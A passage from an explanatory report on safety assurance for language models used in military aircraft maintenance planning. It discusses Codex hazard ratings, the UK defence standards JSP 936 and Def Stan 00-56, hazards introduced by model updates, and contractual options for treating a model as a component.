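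The team also warned about solutions that look correct but don't do what the user wanted, and about users who stop checking, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel". They recommended telling direct customers and eventual users how much expertise it takes to recognise a wrong answer, and whether anyone has certified the system for safety-critical work and, if so, in which fields and on what evidence. A builder could ask a developer for both pieces of information.

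Some of the ratings are hard to defend. The entry on hostile groups using Codex to build weapons falls from 1E to 3E after OpenAI limits the number of requests and the complexity of the code. These limits might make the outcome less likely, but they do not make a weapon less deadly, so the severity should have stayed at 1. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how much each control reduces a risk. The entry's "Improbable" rating also depended on Codex being unable to write more than small, tightly specified programs. Later models do not have that limit, so the rating no longer holds.

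The analysis covered Codex as a service to customers, so it could not trace a hazard through a particular application to a mishap. Khlaaf addressed this limitation in a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, proposing that a general-purpose model be assessed within a defined operating domain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, instead focused on a few dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Other leading developers have similar frameworks. These frameworks address harms that a developer can assess without knowing the application, and leave harms that depend on the application, such as those from a wrong maintenance estimate, to the application's builder.

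### The British rules on AI in defence

Def Stan 00-56 binds contractors, so it cannot require the customer to ask the right questions about a model. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to the ministry's own staff. It covers language models in personnel work and AI in logistics planning, but not ordinary office tools whose results have little consequence. It would presumably cover the maintenance assistant. JSP 936 recognises believable wrong answers as a hazard, warning that "credibly incorrect outputs" from language models may mislead operators into poor decisions.

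Several of its rules bear on the link to the planning application:

- Staff must analyse the hazards that the use of AI introduces, and pass new ones to the people responsible for the whole system's safety.
- Before anyone re-uses an existing model, the person who owns the risk must be satisfied that they have the relevant information about it, including its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.
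- Anything that AI helped to produce must carry a statement to that effect, so the schedule would need a label.
- Where AI advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of the same information.
- Where AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert should check the output.

The rule on re-use is the most useful because it gives the risk owner a reason to refuse. If a developer will not disclose a model's known weaknesses, the risk owner can hardly claim to understand the risk. Externally bought AI must also meet the same standard of confidence as AI made for the ministry, and a supplier that builds on third-party software must argue convincingly that doing so has not undermined confidence in the result.

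The document only recommends the expert check, using the word "should", although this check is the most important protection against a believable wrong answer. The cover note describes the document as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist when it was published. Staff can depart from a requirement if they assess and manage the added risk.

JSP 936 also lets staff argue that AI carries no more risk than the people or technology it replaces. This is a sensible test for the hours estimate, because the base can measure how often its planners were wrong. But one flaw in a model could make every estimate on the base too short in the same week, while planners tend to make different mistakes on different days. Staff who use the argument should therefore compare the worst weeks as well as the averages.

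The ministry has begun to put the policy into practice. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major part of the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with its ethical principles for AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Defence AI Centre has also published a practitioner's handbook, which stresses that teams must manage AI risks continuously as a system changes.

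### Model updates as interface changes

A new version of a model can change what the planning application receives even if the message format stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92%. The benchmark can change as well. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. A builder comparing two versions of a model therefore has to run both on the same set of questions.

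Even an improvement to the model can create a hazard. Suppose the planning supplier tested its software with a model that nearly always gave a number, and a programmer wrote code that treats any text in the hours field as zero. The builder then switches to a model that guesses less. More summaries now contain "unknown", the application records no work left, and the schedule shows unfinished aircraft as ready. The fault was in the application from the start but had no effect until the model improved. Agreeing in writing that the field may contain "unknown", and testing that case, would have exposed the fault earlier.

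An average can also hide new errors. Suppose the old version gets 30 of 3,000 test jobs wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. If 10 of those 15 are bay-door jobs that the old version handled correctly, the update has halved the error rate but added 10 errors to the most dangerous jobs. To catch such errors, JSP 936 requires staff to test both existing and new behaviour after an update. Testers need to sort the results by hazard, because this update would look like an improvement if they checked only the overall score.

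Under clause 11 of Def Stan 00-56, a contractor must update the hazard analysis as necessary after any change, planned or unplanned, and must record the exact configuration of what it delivers. A contractor that installs a change must also plan for a return to the previous version where reasonably practicable. If a language model runs on its developer's computers, the builder of an application that uses it may be unable to return to the old version after the developer withdraws it. The builder should therefore run both versions on the same jobs and finish its tests during the notice period.

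Systems that keep learning in service would make this even harder. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, argues that continual adaptation creates assurance problems that a fixed model does not have. It also notes that existing certification frameworks were written for software that behaves predictably.

### Off-the-shelf item or separate system

A builder can treat the model as an *off-the-shelf item*, like a commercial pump, or as a *separately managed system* whose developer has continuing duties. Def Stan 00-56 applies in full to off-the-shelf products, so the choice changes who does the safety work but doesn't reduce it.

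| Question | Off-the-shelf item | Separately managed system |
|---|---|---|
| What does the builder get? | One fixed version | A service that the developer runs and changes |
| Who answers for a wrong estimate? | The builder | The builder for the application, the developer for its guarantees |
| What does the developer owe? | An accurate description of the model and its limits | Also notice of changes, fault reports and help with investigations |
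| What happens after an update? | Nothing until the builder installs it, then the builder repeats its analysis | The developer checks its guarantees, and the builder checks the interface before switching |
| What is the main weakness? | The builder has to find the model's faults from outside | The developer may refuse to sign |

The off-the-shelf approach makes the builder clearly responsible, since it cannot blame a developer that promised nothing. It works best with a model that the builder runs itself. But the builder learns only from its own tests and incidents. If a bank using the same model discovers that it misreads tables of hours, the builder may not hear about it, even if the developer does.

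Treating the model as a separate system would let the builder benefit from other customers' experience. Def Stan 00-56 already requires contractors to exchange in-service data with those who operate connected products, and the same duty in a contract for a language model would cover the bank's discovery. A defence ministry buying for thousands of users might obtain such terms, but a small firm building one maintenance assistant probably could not. With two companies involved, someone must also be responsible for the whole hazard, as with the bay doors. The builder is the obvious choice because only it knows both the model's output and how that output is used.

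The arrangement to avoid combines the weaknesses of both. The developer runs the model and can change it at any time, but the contract makes the builder responsible for all the consequences. The builder then has to repeat an analysis whenever the model changes, without knowing when it has changed.

For the hours estimate, it is probably enough to treat a fixed version of the model as an off-the-shelf item. The builder can test it on old jobs, and engineers can enter the hours themselves if the developer withdraws that version before its replacement has passed testing.
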